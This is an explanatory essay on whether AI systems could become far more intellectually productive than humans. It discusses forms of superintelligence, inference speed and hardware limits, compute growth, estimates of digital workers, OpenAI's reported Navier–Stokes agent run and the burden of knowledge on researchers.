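# Could AI systems or groups of AIs become far more intellectually productive than humans, and what would that require?

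## What intellectual productivity means and how AI could exceed people in it

Intellectual productivity is the amount of new, correct and valuable intellectual work that a person, a group or a machine produces in a given time. The work may be a proof, a scientific theory, the design of an engine or a treatment for a disease. For most of history only people did such work, but computer programs now do some of it. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have held that machines will eventually produce far more of it than people do, or will produce work that people could not. Others have given reasons to doubt both predictions.

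Most of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. To train a model, a company runs it over a very large amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, then trains it further on examples of good answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Inference means running the finished model to get output. Anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The model writes a command, the tool carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads next. An agent can work through a task with many steps, such as running a statistical analysis,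 finding a fault in it and running it again.

### Why counts of output mislead

New, correct and valuable work is hard to measure, so people count papers, lines of code or tokens instead. These counts can rise without any increase in productivity. A hundred papers that restate a known result add almost nothing to their field. A programmer who replaces a thousand lines of code with a hundred that do the same job has improved the program, even though the line count fell. A model that writes a correct proof in two thousand tokens has produced more than one that writes two million tokens of failed attempts.

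*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) compares five measures of research productivity and finds that they do not move together. Papers per researcher have risen. The paper cites a study of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, which estimates the increase among users of language models at 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. Citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and in experiments people write and code faster with AI. Novelty and the number of breakthroughs show no matching gain. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex language, which used to be associated with better papers, is now associated with weaker ones.

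The works that Castellacci and colleagues cite for the flat measures date from 2011, 2020 and 2023, too early to show much effect from language models. They are evidence of an old gap between volume and progress, but they don't show whether AI is closing it. The same review reports more direct evidence on AI, from an analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers by Hao and colleagues. Researchers who use AI in their work publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations, but AI adoption is associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists study. Part of the difference in paper counts may arise because busy and well-funded groups tend to adopt new tools early. Even if AI caused all of it, publishing more papers doesn't establish that these researchers make more progress.

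### Faster, more and better

A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. These correspond to the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The comparison comes from *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to behave as the original would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over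 900 years). In the same passage, the slower of these two minds sees a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours, so a fast mind would spend much of its time waiting for the outside world.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom's definition, as quoted on the EA Forum, requires that their joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Existing companies fall short of that standard, but they also combine many intellects to do what one could not. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the example of a firm that designs every part of a smartphone, which no single employee could do. The firm can do this because the work divides into parts that individual people can handle, but no firm, however large, could write an operating system in one minute.

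A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom illustrates this with the difference in intelligence between people and other animals. AISafety.info gives an example among humans: Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would have failed to. Nobody can test this intuition, though many scientists would share it.

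Producing more of what people can already produce is different from producing what they cannot. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called thinking that is merely faster than ours "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed.

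In practice the line is blurred. One person could in principle find a proof that takes 900 years of thought, but nobody lives that long, so an ordinary mind that ran fast enough would already do things that no human has done. Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A million fast engineers, for example, might design a mind better than their own. He therefore separates direct reach, the tasks that a form can do as it stands, from indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building the other forms and which he takes to be the same for all three. Some critics go further and deny that any thinking is better in kind, arguing that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.

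### An accounting formula

A rough formula relates the three forms to output. Over any stretch of time,

output = N × s × v × (1 − L)

Here N is the number of workers, whether people or running copies of a model. Their speed, s, is the number of hours of thought each completes per clock hour, with a person at 1. The term v is the value of the new and correct work an hour of thought would yield if nothing were wasted, and L is the share that is wasted. Workers waste effort when they repeat one another's work, spend time coordinating, wait for experiments or make errors that somebody must find. The following sections cover how large each term could become for AI.

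A hypothetical example shows how much output depends on the last term. A research institute of 1,000 people, with s and v both at 1 and a fifth of the work lost, produces 800 units an hour. Suppose 100,000 copies of a model run ten times as fast as a person but get only a tenth of the value out of an hour's thought. If they also lose a fifth of their work, they produce 80,000 units an hour, a hundred times the institute's output. If they lose 99 percent, because most copies rediscover each other's results or because people can check only one result in a hundred, they produce 1,000 units, only a quarter more than the institute. Two people who agree on the number and speed of the machines could therefore still disagree by a factor of 80 about their output. If v is zero because the workers lack an idea that the solution needs, adding more workers or running them faster won't solve the problem.

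The terms also affect one another. A given stock of chips can run more copies or faster ones, so raising N leaves less computing power for raising s. The two are also not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet, which one person working at ten times the speed would find ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only somewhat sooner than one.

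The history of science gives some reason for caution about N. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant estimated from four lists of significant advances that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, since scientists can read and absorb only a small part of what their colleagues publish. Others answered that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. The first explanation seems to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its present pace, which one of them doubted. The estimate was not published and depends on what the makers of the lists thought significant, but the cause of the decline matters more here than the figure. If organisation is to blame, the problem is in L, and machines that share results better than people do might avoid it. But v falls as a field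 matures if the easy discoveries have gone, for machines as well as people.

### How high to set the bar

"Far more productive than humans" could mean more productive than one person, than the best person or than a whole research field. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, uses individuals as the comparison. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

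Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As a concrete example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison uses 2010 because experts with later technology might first build an ASI and give it the problem, which would make them impossible to beat.

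Under the formula, 20,000 experts working for ten years put in 200,000 years of work. An ASI would have to match their result in about one year, which would take 200,000 experts working at once with little lost to poor coordination. It would also have to do this in many fields. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not count as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

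An AI could be far more productive than people without coming close to being an ASI. A system that could only do mathematics, but did it better than any living mathematician, would transform the field without being an ASI. Genewein and colleagues also allow for intermediate systems that match human experts, but don't exceed them, across a broad set of tasks. Such systems could produce a great deal if enough copies were running.

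The case that machines might get so far rests largely on the advantages digital systems have over brains. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow with computing power. Machines can take in and put out information faster, process it faster, and hold more of it in memory. A program can move from one computer to another. Its owner can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. Copying raises N and faster processing raises s. Memory and shared experience may raise v, but that is harder to establish, because a system can know more without thinking better.

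### Where the idea came from, and who doubts it

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. In the best-known version of the argument, from 1965, he reasoned that a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion and said the first such machine would be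 the last invention that people need ever make.

Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, but none did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines. He wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict but might matter more than processing power and memory. He added that machines are easy to copy, and that each copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned.

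In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into premises that can be disputed separately: there will be AI at the human level, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He treats speed separately, so a mind does not count as more intelligent just because it is faster. A "speed explosion" would occur if machines that design processors doubled their own speed every two years of their own working time. In calendar time, the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, so an endless series would take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process well before infinity. In a footnote, he mentions a third possibility, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The explosions in intelligence, speed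 and population correspond to the terms v, s and N, respectively.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind. That objection doesn't affect productivity, since a proof is equally good whether or not its author is conscious.

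More recent sceptics tend to accept that machines can do intellectual work but question how far it will go. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean one whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. David Thorstad doubts that growth can keep accelerating as the intelligence explosion requires. According to the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, systems that learn from human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. If so, v would stay near zero wherever a problem needs a new concept. Other sceptics point out that however much thinking machines can do, running experiments, building factories and conducting clinical trials still take time.

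## Thinking faster and running more copies

A machine that thinks no better than a person could still produce much more by thinking faster or by running as many copies at once. Speed (s) and the number of copies (N) depend mainly on hardware, so they are the easiest terms in the formula above to estimate.

### Neurons and chips

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the speed of neurons with that of computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion clock cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. Signal speed also limits how large a thinking system can be. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine could fill several distant buildings with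 no more internal delay than a brain.

This doesn't mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster. A person recognises a face in about half a second, in which time a neuron can fire at most a hundred times. The brain can do so much in a hundred steps because billions of neurons work at once. A chip has far fewer parts working at once, so it needs many more steps for the same job.

Computer chips lose most of their speed advantage over the brain if one counts operations instead of clock cycles. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the brain but acknowledges that the true number is hard to pin down. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which many AI companies now use, does about 10^16 at low precision, or ten times as many. This compares only the hardware, though. How fast a model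 thinks depends on how the program uses those operations, and a language model uses them awkwardly.

### Why a single stream is slow

A language model can read a prompt quickly because the chips process all its tokens at the same time. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before it. For each new token, the chips fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with each weight. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors) limits the speed of a single stream of text, and a faster processor alone would not speed it up.

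Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 0.87 milliseconds. That puts a ceiling of about 1,150 tokens a second on each stream. (With only a few users the rack can skip parts of the model that nobody needs at that moment, but this saving mostly vanishes above about a hundred users.)

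The rack can use the same reading of the weights for many users at once. In Epoch AI's model, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, the time in milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of B users is whichever is larger:

869 + 0.5B (moving data), or 1.5B (arithmetic)

The 869 is the cost of reading the weights a thousand times, and all the users share it. Below about 870 users the data movement takes longer, and an extra user costs little. Above 870 the arithmetic takes longer, and every extra user slows down everybody else. The formula gives these speeds:

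| Users on the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 670,000 |
| 3,500 | 190 | 670,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 670,000 |

Going from 100 users to 870 slows each of them by 30 percent but multiplies total output by six, so a company that sells tokens has good reason to fill its racks. These speeds are idealised. Epoch AI found that its theoretical model overestimated real experimental results fivefold on average, although the error was smaller for racks with high total output. Engineers who run these systems know this trade-off well. The developers of vLLM (2026), a widely used program for serving models, write that cost efficiency determines how many agents fit on a fixed hardware budget, and latency determines how quickly each one works. Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-AgentPerf* likewise plots the number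 of agents per megawatt against their speed.

The problem is worse for agents because they work with long texts. For each new token, the chips must also read a stored record of everything the agent has read and written so far. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if prompts were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if they were 128,000 tokens long. The stored records may also fill the memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies memory capacity, as distinct from bandwidth, as an extremely important limit on running agents.

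Software can loosen the limit somewhat. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves one read of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates the speedup at about three times for generating text, or 1.6 to 2 times once reading the prompt is included.

### What speed costs

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI measured about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The leading models therefore write about 9 to 18 times faster than people talk, though the clocks of the chips they run on are ten million times faster than neurons.

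Customers can buy more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens a second from the same model, with no change in its abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when Anthropic introduced the mode for Opus 4.6, it charged up to $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25. At that price, an hour of one fast stream cost as much as an hour of fifteen ordinary ones, which together would produce six times as many tokens. The price has since dropped. Vercel, which resells access to models, lists the fast version of Opus 5 at $50 per million output tokens in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*.

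Few buyers would pay such a premium for a task that splits easily into parallel parts. Speed is worth paying for when a person is waiting or when each step needs the result of the one before. Anthropic recommended the standard mode for long autonomous runs.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of its agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort involved on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents, produced about 130 billion output tokens, and took about 88 hours from launch to solution. That averages about 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 tokens a second. The rate is approximate because OpenAI doesn't say whether all 10,000 agents ran the whole time or whether they wrote all of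 the tokens.

Forty-one tokens a second is about twelve times the pace of speech, but it is an ordinary speed for a commercial model. OpenAI seems to have reached its result by running many agents, without needing unusually fast ones. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Converting these 440 years into years of a mathematician's work requires a conversion rate between tokens and human effort, and Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers uses two very different ones. If people think at 380 words a minute, they get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 130 billion tokens equal about 2,200 working years. The other rate comes from software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR timed with human programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took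 a person an hour, which would make the same 130 billion tokens equivalent to between 65 and 650 working years.

An agent that writes 41 tokens a second produces about 148,000 an hour. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it does between about nine minutes and an hour and a half of a programmer's work in that hour. So although it writes twelve times as fast as a person speaks, it works at roughly a programmer's speed or slower. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and mathematics may differ from programming, but the example shows that raw text speed is a poor guide to s.

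An hour of an agent's work can differ in value from an hour of a person's. A model writes out steps that an expert takes silently, and many of its tokens go into attempts that fail. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem also used tokens to send one another 2.7 million messages. In a single career of 440 years, the work of the last century could build on the work of the first three, but here the 440 years were spread over 10,000 agents. At the thinking pace of 380 words a minute, each agent's 13 million tokens amount to about 54 working days. An agent's hour could still be worth more than a person's, because an agent may draw on more of the mathematical literature than any person has read, and human mathematicians had left this problem open for some 90 years.

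The cost was modest for work on this scale. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, its best released model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. MyJoyOnline (2026) put the figure at roughly $10 million. None of these sums is OpenAI's actual cost, because the company used an unreleased model and hasn't said what that model costs to run.

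The run didn't need many chips either, at least if the model was of ordinary size. Together the agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that a single rack running Kimi K2.6 can produce about 400,000 tokens a second with short prompts, and that matching the agents' output with long prompts would take about 40 racks. Nvidia had sold some 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI's model needs ten times as much hardware as Kimi K2.6, the run used less than 1 percent of those racks.

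### Tenfold growth every year

The supply of machine labour is growing much faster than the supply of people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. Their estimate combines three annual changes: hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware multiplies by 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

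If that continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. For each copy of a model it runs today, a company could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. If the growth continued only until the end of this decade, effective compute would increase about a thousandfold.

Of the three factors, the gain from hardware is the least doubtful, having held for six decades. For algorithms, Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of sixfold a year, which would raise the product of the three factors to 22.5. Growth in spending is the most likely to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If that share grew 2.5-fold each year, it would pass 100 percent within five years. Unless the economy starts to grow at an unprecedented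 rate, spending growth will have to slow well before the end of the decade.

Genewein and colleagues also consider the case where spending doesn't grow. They expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which makes it about a million times cheaper after ten years. A job that now needs $1 billion of computing would then cost just under $1,000. The gap between a million and ten billion comes almost entirely from the assumption about spending.

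Effective compute doesn't directly measure the number of workers, because the usual estimates of algorithmic progress concern training, while the number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs to run. The evidence on inference is thinner but points to a similar rate of growth. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of running open models rises about threefold a year. Epoch AI expects hardware to contribute another factor of 3.4 a year for a model of fixed size. Multiplied together, these again give about tenfold growth a year.

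Recent growth in hardware has been faster still. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests the world's AI chips could serve at once. The index grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of only 2.6. Much of the difference came from Nvidia's newer chips, which are better suited to agents' long texts. Epoch AI doesn't expect a repeat, because Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as its older H200, but the next generation should serve only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. In a test with a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that the index implied.

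Prices have fallen even faster than costs. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. But prices also reflect competition between companies and the profit they are willing to give up, so they are a poor guide to how many copies the hardware can run.

### How many workers is that?

Epoch AI asked in October 2025 how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. It estimated that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person's working day equals 240,000 tokens, that output would match 80 million workers. Using the rate from METR's software tasks instead, it would match between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

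An older method estimates the number of workers by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI could do about 10^25 operations a day, and a brain doing 10^15 operations a second does nearly 10^20 a day, so OpenAI's computing power would equal that of about 100,000 workers. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 70, even though both are based on the same company's chips. The brain method assumes that a model needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, but it evidently needs much less for translation or routine code.

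01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, estimates that the world could support 8 million digital workers based on companies' revenue, 6.8 million based on the number of chips and 15.4 million based on electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million was for OpenAI alone, which it credited with computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. The world had the equivalent of over 15 million H100s at the time, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Scaled up in proportion, Epoch AI's estimate would mean nearly 100 million workers worldwide, roughly 6 to 14 times 01.me's figures.

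Counting streams of text instead of workers avoids the exchange rate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could run 14 million to 570 million streams of Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length. This assumes 35 tokens a second per stream, which Epoch AI regards as about the lowest speed users will accept. In October 2026 it estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent that never stops also works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as a person.

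AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for rapid AI progress, expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That speed is 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, a second, about 13 times as fast as Opus 5. The forecast relies on specialised inference chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Counting AGIs*, which compares methods for such estimates, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives, running at ten times human speed or more soon after.

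Counts of all the tokens that models process, rather than only those they write, are especially likely to overstate how much work the models do, because they include text the models reread. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text the agents have already read.

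Even the low estimates would matter for research if models could do everything that researchers do. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom are not researchers, and 400,000 digital workers would be 40 times as many. Whether models can do all of a researcher's work matters more than the headcount. These estimates treat a digital worker as equal to a person only on tasks the models can already perform, so they don't cover the tasks models can't do.

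### Objections to the headcount

Better models may cost more to run, in which case the number of copies of the best model would grow much more slowly than the number of copies at a fixed level of quality. If hardware capacity grows 3.4 times a year and the best model needs twice as much computing each year, the number of copies grows only 1.7 times a year, before any gain in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large share of useful work might require larger models, and that competition could force people to use them. In cyber-defence, for example, a cheaper model is little help against an attacker with a better one. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, though part of the difference was probably profit.

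The usual reply is correct that last year's best model soon becomes cheap, and this is enough for routine work. But it doesn't help with problems that only the newest model can solve, which make up much of the most valuable research. Falling prices are therefore a reason to expect a very large output of work at or somewhat below the frontier, but they give less reason to expect the same growth at the frontier itself.

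Chips and electricity are also in short supply. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in early 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder, which cites Epoch AI's figures. Memory may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. Analysts expect memory supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027, according to TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, and the chairman of one large producer expects the shortage to last through 2030.

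Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in chips, energy and investment can nevertheless continue until 2030, though it lists chips and energy among the things that could slow it. The shortages still make research compete with other customers for the available chips. A company that wants to run a million artificial researchers has to use chips that could have served paying customers. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply, for a model of fixed size, is growing 3.4-fold a year.

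The objection that copies think alike is more fundamental, because adding hardware doesn't solve the problem. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so it tends to have the same habits and blind spots. The model's output is partly random, so two copies will often try different things, but both are limited to what the model is reasonably likely to produce. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance on the rest. One copy per problem would solve 0.5 percent of the set on average. A hundred copies per problem would solve about 32 percent, a thousand would solve nearly half, and even a million could not solve more than half.

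In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from the available experiments that more agents help solve many problems sooner, but that the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He says that the data are sparse and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

Researchers can get more variety by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing models from different companies. They can also give each copy a different question. The economics blog Noahpinion points out that a large group of agents can work on many problems in parallel, whether or not it can solve any one problem faster. Adding copies also doesn't lower their average ability, as can happen when a human research workforce grows. The blog cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the expansion of the US research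 sector brought in less able people and lowered average researcher ability by 37 to 53 percent.

The objection seems right about single hard problems but much weaker for science as a whole, which has far more open questions than people to work on them. Parallel workers also lose output by repeating one another's work.

### What this route requires

Thinking faster and running more copies both require a model that can do the work. More speed also requires memory that delivers data faster, or methods that produce more than one token each time the weights are read. It requires an operator willing to leave part of an expensive rack idle, and a task limited mainly by thinking time. More copies require chips, memory and power, and enough separate work to keep them busy.

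Hardware may be the smallest of these problems. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. If 20,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they put in 400 million hours over the decade. At 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of human work, the rate from METR's software tasks, that is 40 to 400 trillion tokens. Generating them within one year takes between 1.3 and 13 million tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 500 million tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, even with very long prompts, so less than 3 percent of them would be enough. A much larger model would need a larger share, and a rate based on short programming tasks probably overstates how productive models would be on ten-year problems. Even so, the world already has the hardware to generate that much text, but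 no current model can match a whole research field merely by generating it.

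## Learning, remembering and sharing what is learned

Researchers spend years learning a field before they contribute to it, and they keep learning as they work. An AI company can train one model and run any number of copies, each with everything the model learned. But AI systems are still weak at learning on the job, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed however much work its copies do.

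### The burden of knowledge

Scientists have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates. The economist Jones (2008) calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*.

Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

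Jones found signs of both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at which inventors received their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone also became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next. The age figure is the least certain because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

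Age at first patent hardly differs between fields. It is about 29 for furniture and about 29 for nuclear technology. Team size differs a great deal, from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their careers. Few would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so fields with more to learn end up with narrower specialists instead of older ones. In the model,

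cost of becoming an expert = (b × D)^ε

where D is the depth of knowledge in the field, b is the breadth of it that a researcher masters and ε is a positive constant. If D doubles and researchers study no longer than before, b has to halve. Researchers with narrower knowledge have fewer ideas, so the economy needs more and more of them to keep growing at the same rate.

Every human researcher has to learn existing knowledge separately, because people can't hand it over the way they can hand over a machine. An AI company only has to train each model once. Noahpinion therefore argues that AI "just annihilates this constraint", since a model can absorb a whole literature quickly and move to a new field more easily than a person can.

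*Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes that the burden explains why progress takes more effort than it used to. Ideas may face more obstacles before becoming products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. Jones himself allows that the easiest discoveries may also be running out. If these other causes matter more, researchers who arrive fully trained will speed up science by less than his model implies.

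### Reading widely and connecting little

Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says that GPT-5.2 "has read substantially every paper written in the last 30 years". In The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, he adds that a scientist can always find a collaborator in a neighbouring field, but not a thousand collaborators in a thousand fields. Weil is describing his own company's product, but the leading models have clearly been trained on far more text than any person could read.

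In October 2025, Weil and other senior people at OpenAI announced on X that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in old research papers, and the OpenAI staff deleted their posts.

The announcement's claim of discovery was wrong, but the result was useful as a literature search because the problems had been considered open even though their solutions were already published. Weil later argued that sparing people from work on solved problems is itself a form of acceleration. In the formula for output, a better literature search reduces L, the share of effort that is wasted.

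It is still puzzling that language models with so much knowledge have made so few discoveries by combining it. A person who remembered millions of papers would presumably notice many links that nobody else had seen. The way the models work suggests some possible reasons. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and no step tests whether a method in one paper answers a question in another. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, so somebody has to decide which are worth trying. A model also tends to use the knowledge in its weights only when the prompt calls for it. And it loses a half-formed connection when the conversation ends, whereas a person can return to one a month later.

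If that is right, the early models had much of the knowledge they needed but no process for searching it. Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer and given them tools to search the literature. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving one Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". Tao cautioned that many of these problems had never received systematic attention, and estimated that AI tools could solve only 1 to 2 percent of open problems with minimal human help. His estimate predates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and is probably too low for the newest models. According to Noahpinion, AI now regularly combines results from distant parts of mathematics.

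### Copying and averaging

A trained model is a file, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer all of Kimi K2.6 in under seven minutes. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a company could train one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, run large numbers of copies of it while there is demand, and then halt them without losing anything.

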